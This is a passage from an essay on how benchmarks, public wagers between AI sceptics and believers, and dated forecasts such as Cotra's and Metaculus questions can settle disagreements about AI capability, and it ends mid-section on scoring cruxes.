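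The last requirement is a fixed harness, which matters even when everyone behaves well. In OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam in November, Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the organisers had excluded nine tasks in which a substitute model took over from Fable. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points, but it is hard to know how much would remain under equal conditions.

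Meeting all these requirements makes a score trustworthy, but it does not broaden the claim that the score supports. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch. It would have failed the 85% test, but it scored higher than the previous year's competition winner did on a somewhat different set of puzzles. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, its entry for an earlier prize used a small open-source language model that wrote and ran programs to play the games. A system with narrow abilities can evidently do well on these tests, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a high score for a sceptic about general intelligence.

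### Why imperfect benchmarks still help

Benchmarks have changed the minds of people who were hard to persuade. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a US defence agency's first benchmark for speech recognition showed that the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped dry up funding for the field. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of identifying what is in photographs, and many researchers who had ignored such networks began using them.

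The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, profiled in Quanta, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are badly broken but can be repaired, and he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Part of his explanation is that benchmarks often rank systems more reliably than they score them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original method as closely as they could. Every system they tried did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems that did better on the old test nearly always did better on the new one too.

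This helps someone choosing between two systems, but it is much less useful to a sceptic whose pass mark is an absolute score, since a system that scored 90% on the old photographs would have scored closer to 78% on the new ones. Comparing systems this way also assumes that their developers have prepared about equally for the test. Hardt and his colleagues have proposed giving every model the same practice on a task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage merely because its developer trained for the format.

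Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of general capability. This works because systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations for this pattern. AI systems may have some general ability that affects all the scores, or companies may buy training data for every subject at once. If the second is right, high scores on ten benchmarks could mean only that a company had prepared for those ten, and they would be little help in predicting its system's score on an eleventh.

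To tell these explanations apart, Epoch uses tests that developers are unlikely to have prepared for. One uses puzzles from a game that Epoch has not named. Systems have improved at these puzzles anyway, which is evidence for some general ability. In another, systems rebuild large pieces of software, and they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Either result would have been hard to achieve just by buying training data for popular tests.

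Epoch has also built a benchmark that tests whether an AI system gets better with experience, by having it play the same long board game repeatedly. In August 2026, systems played reasonably well from the start but improved little or not at all from one game to the next. Patel could adopt this benchmark as one of his tests of learning on the job, but he would have to say now how much improvement, over how many games, would change his mind.

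## Public bets between sceptics and believers

People can decide what a benchmark score means after they see it, but two people who bet on a result have to agree on the wording beforehand. By paying, the loser publicly admits that the result went against them. Most of the recent bets about AI have been small relative to the bettors' incomes, so onlookers can learn more from the terms and from what the loser says than from the money.

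### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, marked ChatGPT's answers to his latest midterm exam in labour economics and gave it 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, he gave a more general reason for doubt, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at Epoch AI, argued that the same D was a sign of rapid progress, because ten years earlier a computer could seldom give even a coherent answer to such questions.

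Under their bet, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks it as he would a student. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam is flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accept, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. Caplan was generous to accept Tabarrok, who had already assured him that existing AIs could beat most of their economics students.

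GPT-4 came out two months later. Barnett gave it the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on, tried to mark as strictly as Caplan would, and awarded it 66, with an A starting at 60. A reader then ran the exam again for Caplan. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-best mark in his class. GPT-4's answers differed between the two runs, and it got a question about credit markets right in Barnett's run and wrong in the reader's. On the two longer questions, Caplan gave it 32 marks out of 40 and Barnett gave it 17. Both totals earn an A, but the grade of a system nearer the boundary could depend on the run and the marker.

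Caplan wrote that he was surprised and dismayed. He first suspected that GPT-4's training data had included his blog post about the exam. Several knowledgeable friends assured him that it had not, but his next exam gave stronger evidence against memorisation, because it was for a course he had never taught before and there were no past papers. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. GPT-4 may have read the essays behind some of the questions, but Caplan expected his students to know them too.

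Caplan's comments make it possible to estimate how far he changed his mind. He had expected AI to get about as many As as Bs by 2029. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of an A on each of six exams, it would get at least five As only 11% of the time (7 ÷ 64). After GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which gave Barnett an 85–90% chance. A change from 11% to 85–90% multiplies the odds by between 45 and 75. That is a large change after one exam, but the speed of the improvement had surprised him as much as the mark.

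In 2023 Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," but he declined to concede. He might still win by luck, and he noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay. He does not seem to have conceded or paid since, and the terms require neither before 2029. The delay makes the bet less useful to onlookers, who have his frank statement but no official result.

### Alexander's five pictures

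In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and a lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the problems showed what these systems fundamentally lacked, an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building an AI with all of a person's intelligence.

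Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, he and his opponent would give five prompts to the best image generator available. One prompt asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The generator would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced an image that was correct "in every particular". If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

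After three months, Alexander claimed victory, saying that Google's Imagen had got three of the five pictures right. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran a company that labels data for AI developers, asked his staff to judge. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In January 2024 Chen's team judged the next generation of images and accepted two of the five. This infuriated traders on prediction markets, who had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023.

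On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five pictures correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and accepted the ball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint. Alexander asks Vitor for the $100 in his post, which doesn't include a reply from Vitor.

The terms were easier than they look, because the generator had ten tries at each prompt. A generator that drew a correct image only one time in ten would get at least one correct image for a given prompt about 65% of the time, and would win the bet about 77% of the time. 4o did much better than the terms required. Alexander himself thinks the judges were right to reject the earlier models, which he says got some details right by coincidence.

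A more serious weakness is that the prompts had been on a popular blog for three years, so a developer could have practised on them. If Gwern had kept five similar prompts secret until the last day, nobody could have raised this doubt.

The bet refutes the prediction that image generators would still be failing at this in 2025. Alexander also takes the result to support his view that what people call real understanding is pattern matching at a deeper level. The bet can't show that, because Vitor could accept the result and conclude that 4o has the internal model that DALL-E 2 lacked. Alexander reports that 4o failed on a longer prompt, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compares this to a person forgetting part of a long instruction after hearing it once, but admits he can't prove the comparison.

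### Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones

Barnett, the believer in the bet with Caplan, had been the sceptic in an earlier one. In 2022 he and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, offered to bet up to $1,000 against a post's claim that it was time to sound the alarm because transformative AI was close. They thought the claim was greatly overstated.

They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on a prediction-market site, quotes several:

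- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions
- a single training run with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- a score above 90% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, without a calculator

The others included a robot that could do the washing-up from start to finish at close to human speed. One person took the 2026 bet, with each side staking $500. Another took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

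Within months, Google's Minerva model had scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett then looked through the problems himself and found that many were routine exercises. He had previously relied on descriptions of them as competition mathematics. He also noticed that the previous record of 6.9%, which had made the benchmark look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. The low score reflected a failure of elicitation, because people had made little effort to raise it, but Barnett had taken it as a sign of how far AI had to go.

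Barnett conceded in March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. In an explanation also quoted on Manifold, Barnett said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the past trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

Barnett could have refused to concede. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on each of its 57 subjects, which it had probably not done. He said that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality, which would not be very interesting. His concession is more useful to onlookers than a technical win would have been, because he gave reasons that anyone can check.

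The number of milestones also worked against the sceptics, since they would lose if any two of the seven were met. If they had given each milestone only a 30% chance, independent of the others, they should still have expected to lose about two times in three. Progress on one milestone tends to come with progress on others, which changes the figure, but someone who doubts seven separate claims can easily forget how likely it is that two of them will come true.

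### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, signed the most ambitious of these bets on 30 December 2024. They took its ten tasks from Marcus's essays about what AGI would have to do, leaving out physical ones such as cooking. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* records their agreement that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Most bets don't state what the result would mean.

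If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Developers may adapt a system to each task, but may not use ten completely separate systems. The resources used per task should be modest, "say" $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

The table separates what a stranger could check in each task from what depends on opinion.

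| Task | A stranger could check | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Answers about plot and characters; no invented events | Whether it knows when to laugh |
| Follow a new novel | The same kind of answers | What is clear to ordinary readers beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | A reliable source for every fact | Whether they are engaging and match The New York Times |
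| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Progress compared with people's | Which games count, and what the basics are |
| Write legal briefs | Whether every cited case exists | Whether the argument is cogent and persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length, and results on agreed tests | Whether there are bugs that the tests missed |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can verify | Whether the software accepts them | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original |
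| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | How much people helped | Nearly everything else |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | How much people helped | Nearly everything else |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | How much people helped | Whether the discovery changes its field |

Anyone could judge most of the first seven tasks if somebody wrote the questions and pass marks. But Brundage needs eight, so even if AI does all seven, he can win only if the judges also decide, as a matter of taste, that a book, a screenplay or a discovery is good enough for a famous prize. They cannot wait for the prizes themselves, since Nobel committees often take decades.

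The judges have a great deal of freedom. Marcus and Brundage did not name them at the start but will choose them by agreement, and the judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They may also count a task as done if it was technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody had tried it. This is sensible because a company may never bother to build a system that writes obituaries, for example. But it also lets the judges award Brundage a task that no AI has performed, and a sceptic who took the bet expecting a demonstration might then feel cheated.

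Marcus and Brundage later amended the task about proofs, which had originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about how they had set it up. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the task, the test became 20 papers from different fields that use only theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or within *N* further pages of reading. A system must get all 20 right to pass. The change was announced as a softening, though a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time. The change was fair because both sides made it openly and long before the deadline, but they left the value of *N* to be announced.

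In 2025 Marcus made an interim forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor judged him correct in *2025 in AI predictions* and thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task, but this was her opinion and she ran no tests. She also quotes Brundage, who in 2025 still expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Early on, 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. GPT-6 Astra's later performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that AI could do the video-game task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial games.

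### Two tests with Turing's name

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor believed that human intelligence depends on having a body, feelings and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not acquire by reading. He thought a judge could identify the machine by asking about these things.

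Their rules require three judges, who each spend two hours in typed conversation with the computer and two hours with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as those of two of the three people.

In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave each judge five minutes to talk to a person and a machine at once, after which the judge had to pick the person. The judges were students and people paid to take part in online studies. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA 23% of the time.

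Both models had instructions to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. Whether GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test therefore depends on the harness, even within the same experiment.

The experiment was better than the bet's test in some ways. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and ran about a thousand games, while the bet relies on three judges, who could easily be unlucky or unusually gullible. But five minutes leaves little time to ask about Kapor's subject. In the bet's two-hour interviews, a judge can invent a game and teach it to the candidate, or return to a childhood story to check whether the details have changed. A machine that passes for human in five minutes of small talk may fail in the longer interview, and nobody can work out its chances there from the 73%.

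Kurzweil could not claim the money anyway, because no other Turing test will play any part in deciding the bet, according to a rule quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The rule prevents Kapor from losing because a machine passed an easier test, and it would equally protect Kurzweil if a machine failed a harder one. At one point traders on Manifold gave AI a 63% chance of passing the bet's own, longer test by the end of 2029, so evidently many of them thought the outcome was still undecided.

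### The growth bet of August 2026

Some sceptics accept that AI can do remarkable things but doubt that it will transform the economy soon. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on this on 14 August 2026, and within two days he and four others had publicly agreed terms on the social network X. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth (2026)* records the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it will not. At roughly the long-run American rate of 2% a year, growth of 15% takes about seven years.

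The bet uses real gross domestic product per capita from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and compares each quarter with the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a slump and recovers to 102 a year later. It has grown by 16% in a year but is only 2% above its previous peak, so the believers would not win. Moll proposed the comparison with earlier peaks, which keeps his side from losing because of a recovery that has nothing to do with AI.

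MacAskill proposed a one-sentence clause saying that "per capita" should count only human beings. Without it, his side could lose the $300,000 bet even during explosive economic growth if officials ever added AI systems to the population, because output per head would then fall.

The bettors also planned for a close result. The bureau publishes several estimates of each quarter's output as more data come in. Normally the first release to show growth of 15% ends the bet. But if a release shows between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the bureau's third estimate of that quarter and ignore later revisions. The terms are weaker on payment and disputes. No one holds the money, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay. The bettors will choose an arbiter only if a dispute arises, and by then each side will know which arbiter would suit it.

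The criterion does not mention AI, which makes the bet easy to settle, and hardly anything other than AI could make a rich country grow so fast. But a win for the sceptics in 2034 would be weak evidence about what AI can do, because AI might by then be able to do most office work while firms were still slow to adopt it.

### What stakes and odds reveal

Someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* gains on average only if the probability of winning is above:

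a ÷ (a + b)

The table applies this to the believers' side of each bet. A believer who cares only about money should accept if she thinks her chance of winning is above the figure in the last column, and a sceptic who cares only about money should accept if he thinks her chance is below it.

| Bet | Believer risks | To win | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan's exams | $500 | $500 | 50% |
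| Alexander's pictures | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| Milestones by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |
| Marcus and Brundage | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Growth by 2033 | $1 | $4 | 20% |

The odds in a bet give only a limit on each person's belief. Marcus could think that AI had an 80% chance of doing eight tasks and still take the bet gladly. He and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence. Moll might put the chance of explosive growth at 19% or at one in a thousand. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet on the milestones when he took it, but at 3 to 1 in his favour, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

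Even these limits can mislead, because bettors may have motives other than profit. Marcus and Brundage have each promised to give away their full stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity. A person may also use a bet as insurance. Remmelt, who bets on a crash in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, explains that he is treating the bet as a hedge and would put his winnings into building a movement. He might sensibly accept odds he would refuse if he only wanted a profit.

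Bets on the end of the world are the hardest to interpret, since nobody can collect if the world ends. Caplan's solution is to pay the pessimist first. He made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone. Econlib (2017) gives a clear test, under which Caplan wins if there are still people on the Earth's surface. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a new bet with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid him $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

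The bet is equivalent to a loan at about 19% a year above inflation that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. If Colburn could otherwise borrow at 5% above inflation, $250 would cost him about $304 to repay after four years. The bet is then worth taking only if he thinks the chance of doom is above about 39%, the point at which his expected repayment on the bet is about the same ($500 × 0.61). If he could otherwise borrow only at 19%, the bet would be worth taking at almost any chance of doom. An observer therefore can't infer his beliefs from the bet without knowing the interest rate he could get elsewhere.

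A person's other investments may also matter more than the bet. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not upend the American economy within three years. A reader of the economist Arnold Kling's blog remarked that anyone who owned shares would gain far more than that from an AI boom, and that reputation was the real incentive. A bettor's reputation also depends on which bets he chooses. Barnett credits Caplan with 24 wins in a row before their bet, but Caplan's own readers have asked whether he picks opponents whose public claims are very irrational. If he does, his record shows good judgement about when to bet, but is weaker evidence of how he would do on a hard question.

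### Losing a bet without changing one's mind

Caplan changed his mind about exams and called GPT-4 the exception to his rule about new technologies, but he has not become a believer in general. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he takes the sceptical side of another wager with Barnett, on whether world output will exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year by 2043. In 2026 he acknowledged that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffed at the idea that it would cause human extinction. These positions are consistent, because an AI can be excellent at economics exams without making the world economy grow by 30% in a year.

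His choice of exams is open to criticism. His stated doubt was that AI would be another overrated technology, and a reader objected at the time that passing exams is not economically useful except to students who want to cheat. The exams were a proxy he could mark himself, and GPT-4's success on them left most of his original doubt untested.

A bettor can also lose a bet they already thought they would probably lose. The economist Tyler Cowen lost a bet to Caplan, and a commenter on Caplan's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016) pointed out that Cowen had claimed only that his side had more than a 9% chance of winning. Someone who gives a claim a 15% chance learns little when it turns out to be false. Another commenter said they would have thought more of Cowen's complaints about betting if he had made them before he lost.

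The wording of a bet sometimes fails to match the real disagreement. In 2008 Caplan bet the commentator Mark Steyn that no large member would officially leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not leave until 31 January 2020, so Caplan won. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan praises Steyn for conceding that Britain was still a member at the deadline, without claiming that he had really won. Steyn kept his opinion about where Britain was heading. If Britain had left a month earlier, Caplan would have lost, even though their real argument was about whether the union was close to collapse, and it was not.

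Deadlines cause the same trouble, as they did in Levy's chess bet. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning within three years, but thought that many or all of deBoer's conditions would fail within six or eight. If Kling is right, deBoer could win the bet in 2029 and still be wrong about AI in 2034. Before betting, each bettor should write down which claim he would drop if he lost, and what probability he would then give to the wider view.

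### Drafting the terms

Bettors can predict an event correctly and still lose on a technicality in the rules. Prediction market traders have a rude word for people this happens to, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. Bettors can avoid some of these losses by thinking of unusual cases in advance and agreeing how to settle them. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to count goods that autonomous AIs make in outer space, even if official statistics leave them out.

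DeBoer's wager shows how extra conditions can hurt the person who adds them. He wins only if every condition holds. *zeshen's Shortform* lists the conditions, which include unemployment of no more than 18%, limits on changes in output and productivity, and no official occupational category losing half its jobs. If five independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, there is only a 59% chance that all five will hold. Kling was especially worried about the occupational condition, because deBoer had not said how broad a category must be. If a small occupation shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, deBoer could lose even though the rest of the labour market had hardly changed.

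A vague word does less harm if the bettors name the person who will interpret it. Michael Druggan has bet an opponent $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematics by the end of 2030, and Daniel Litt will decide the answer on that day. Nobody could define "interesting" to everyone's satisfaction, but people can read Litt's opinions now and guess how he will lean. Besiroglu has a bet with Litt about whether AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* at a cost of no more than $100,000 each. The cost limit is precise, but the two could quarrel over "good enough" unless someone else decides.

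The bettors should also say when an early result ends the bet. Caplan's terms with Karnofsky require payment and a public concession within three months of the outcome becoming unambiguous. His bet with Barnett has no such rule, so it could stay open until 2029 even if every new model gets an A.

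## Dated forecasts and panels of disagreeing experts

The odds in a bet show only an upper or lower limit on the probability each bettor assigns to the event. A forecaster who publishes a date and a probability states her belief directly and doesn't need an opponent. But she usually decides for herself whether she was right.

### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who devised the birthday-party task, published ten such forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She checked the forecasts in mid-August and published her verdicts in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

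| Area | About 80% likely | August | About 20% likely | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that she could not easily tell from a festival entry | Not done |
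| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result was the clearest. In 2025 AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard but failed the hardest problem, and in July 2026 several got full marks. It was almost as clear that no AI had organised a wedding. Cotra thought people would pay for an AI that could, and that she would have heard about the first success. She expected agents' unreliability and poor judgement to hurt them badly in a project of that size.

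In January Cotra had said she would rely on friends who understood AI well to judge any task that was hard to test. In August she delegated much of the work to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They disagreed about the party. Fable judged that an AI had probably planned one without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged this unlikely. Fable also accepted the four-minute video at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. That request corrected the mistake, and anyone who uses an AI judge should also ask for the best examples.

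Cotra's January rules could have settled part of her doubt about the party. Where the budget was unclear, she allowed the AI to spend about what a person would charge for the same task, so an agent that cost more than a parent would like but less than a party planner should count. Her rules did not cover her other doubt, which was about the trouble of setting up the agent.

### Why two tasks say more than one

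If Cotra had forecast only the party, a success would have shown little about whether her view of AI was better than a more optimistic one. Suppose that an optimist gave the party a 98% chance and the wedding 70%, while a doubter gave them 40% and 2%. If any system that can organise a wedding can also organise a party, there are three possible results:

| Result by the deadline | Doubter | Cotra | Optimist |
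|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Party only | 38% | 60% | 28% |
| Both | 2% | 20% | 70% |

A successful party on its own slightly favours the optimist, who gave it 98% against Cotra's 80%. But a year with a successful party and no wedding is about twice as probable on Cotra's view as on the optimist's (60% against 28%), and about 1.6 times as probable as on the doubter's. With the second task included, the results can show that Cotra expected too much or too little.

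The two tasks have to be far enough apart in difficulty for this to work. If AI first manages both in the same month, the second adds almost no information. Cotra admitted that her video tasks were too close, because most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film may lie in making four coherent minutes.

Ten forecasts are also too few to show whether her probabilities were well chosen. If each of the five easier tasks had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, at least four would succeed 74% of the time. If each had only a 60% chance, at least four would still succeed 34% of the time, so seeing four or more successes would favour her 80% figure over 60% by a ratio of only about 2. The tasks are not actually independent, since one good new model could do several of them.

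### Precise tasks favour AI

Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But she added that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI than most tasks.

Wiblin (2026) explains in the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that when a computer can check automatically whether an attempt has succeeded, developers can have a model make many attempts and reinforce whatever worked. This method suits programming and mathematics, but not dealing with a caterer who has changed his mind. The clearer a pre-committed criterion is, the more easily a developer can train for it. A sceptic who commits only to tests she can specify exactly will therefore tend to choose ones that AI passes early, and passing them will be weaker evidence that it can do the untidy work she had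 in mind.

A precise forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% chance that a leading system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's audit found faulty checks in about 16% of the benchmark's problems, so a score above 90% may partly reflect fixes the system remembered.

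Ren and Khoja dealt with vaguer tasks in two ways. They gave a 40% chance that AI will outperform most mathematicians in every area of research by the end of 2028, and named Daniel Litt as the judge, who can give an answer on the day. They gave an 85% chance that the problem of false statements by AI will be roughly solved by then, and one way to meet that test is for people to acknowledge widely that such errors almost never happen. The second forecast is harder to settle because people could argue for years about what is widely acknowledged.

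### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a site where thousands of people make forecasts, has had a question open since January 2020 on when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots
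- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of understanding pronouns
- score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress in the game. This requirement stops a developer from bundling four separate programs and calling the result general.

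The Winograd part became outdated first. In a typical item, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what is too big. The designers wanted questions that a program could not answer from statistics about which words occur together. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated, at least on the existing set of questions, so a pass no longer shows what the designers intended. The SAT part is now very easy for systems that get full marks at the Olympiad.

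The Loebner contest can no longer judge the Turing test part, because it last took place in 2019, when nobody had yet won the silver medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), attracted only five forecasters, whose median answer was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The question on weakly general AI survived because a system only has to pass a test *of the type* that would win the medal, but someone must now decide what that type is. Metaculus's administrators have pointed to old transcripts in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd questions, which suggests that five minutes of small talk would not be enough.

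*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this part is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which a person tries to make the system fail. That was a good prediction of which part would be left. A judge can learn what current systems do badly and ask about it, whereas exam questions stay the same while systems improve.

Two requirements remain, a Turing test with capable judges and a demonstration that one system can do all four things, including the Atari game. Fable's success at *Pokémon* makes the Atari game look achievable. That game is decades old and no company gains much by playing it under these rules, so the delay may reflect lack of interest as much as lack of ability.

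The forecasts support this reading. In August 2025, the median forecast on the question Anthony (2020) wrote was April 2027. By October 2025 it was October 2027, and in July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions gave August 2028. The expected date slipped by sixteen months in a year when AI improved quickly at almost everything the question covers. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI, but it seems more likely that they were estimating when somebody would run the remaining tests and get a ruling, rather than when AI would be able to pass them.

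Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a companion question with harder tests, has a better plan for settling the answer. It can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the system's developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The vote means the question can still be resolved if a contest ends. Accepting the developers' statement is riskier, since a company that wants to announce general AI would be supplying the evidence for its own claim.

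### Two groups look for a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, began by asking which results would change people's minds. Cotra and Metaculus had not asked this when they chose their tests. In April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would bring their views closer. The participants disagreed about the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Although this is a question about danger, many of the proposed cruxes (questions whose answers could change participants' minds) were about what AI would be able to do.

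*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were two subject experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Participants read, argued online and met opponents by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

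The estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions were only partly responsible for that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

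The two groups also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would consider the risk if the answer were "yes".

### How to score a crux

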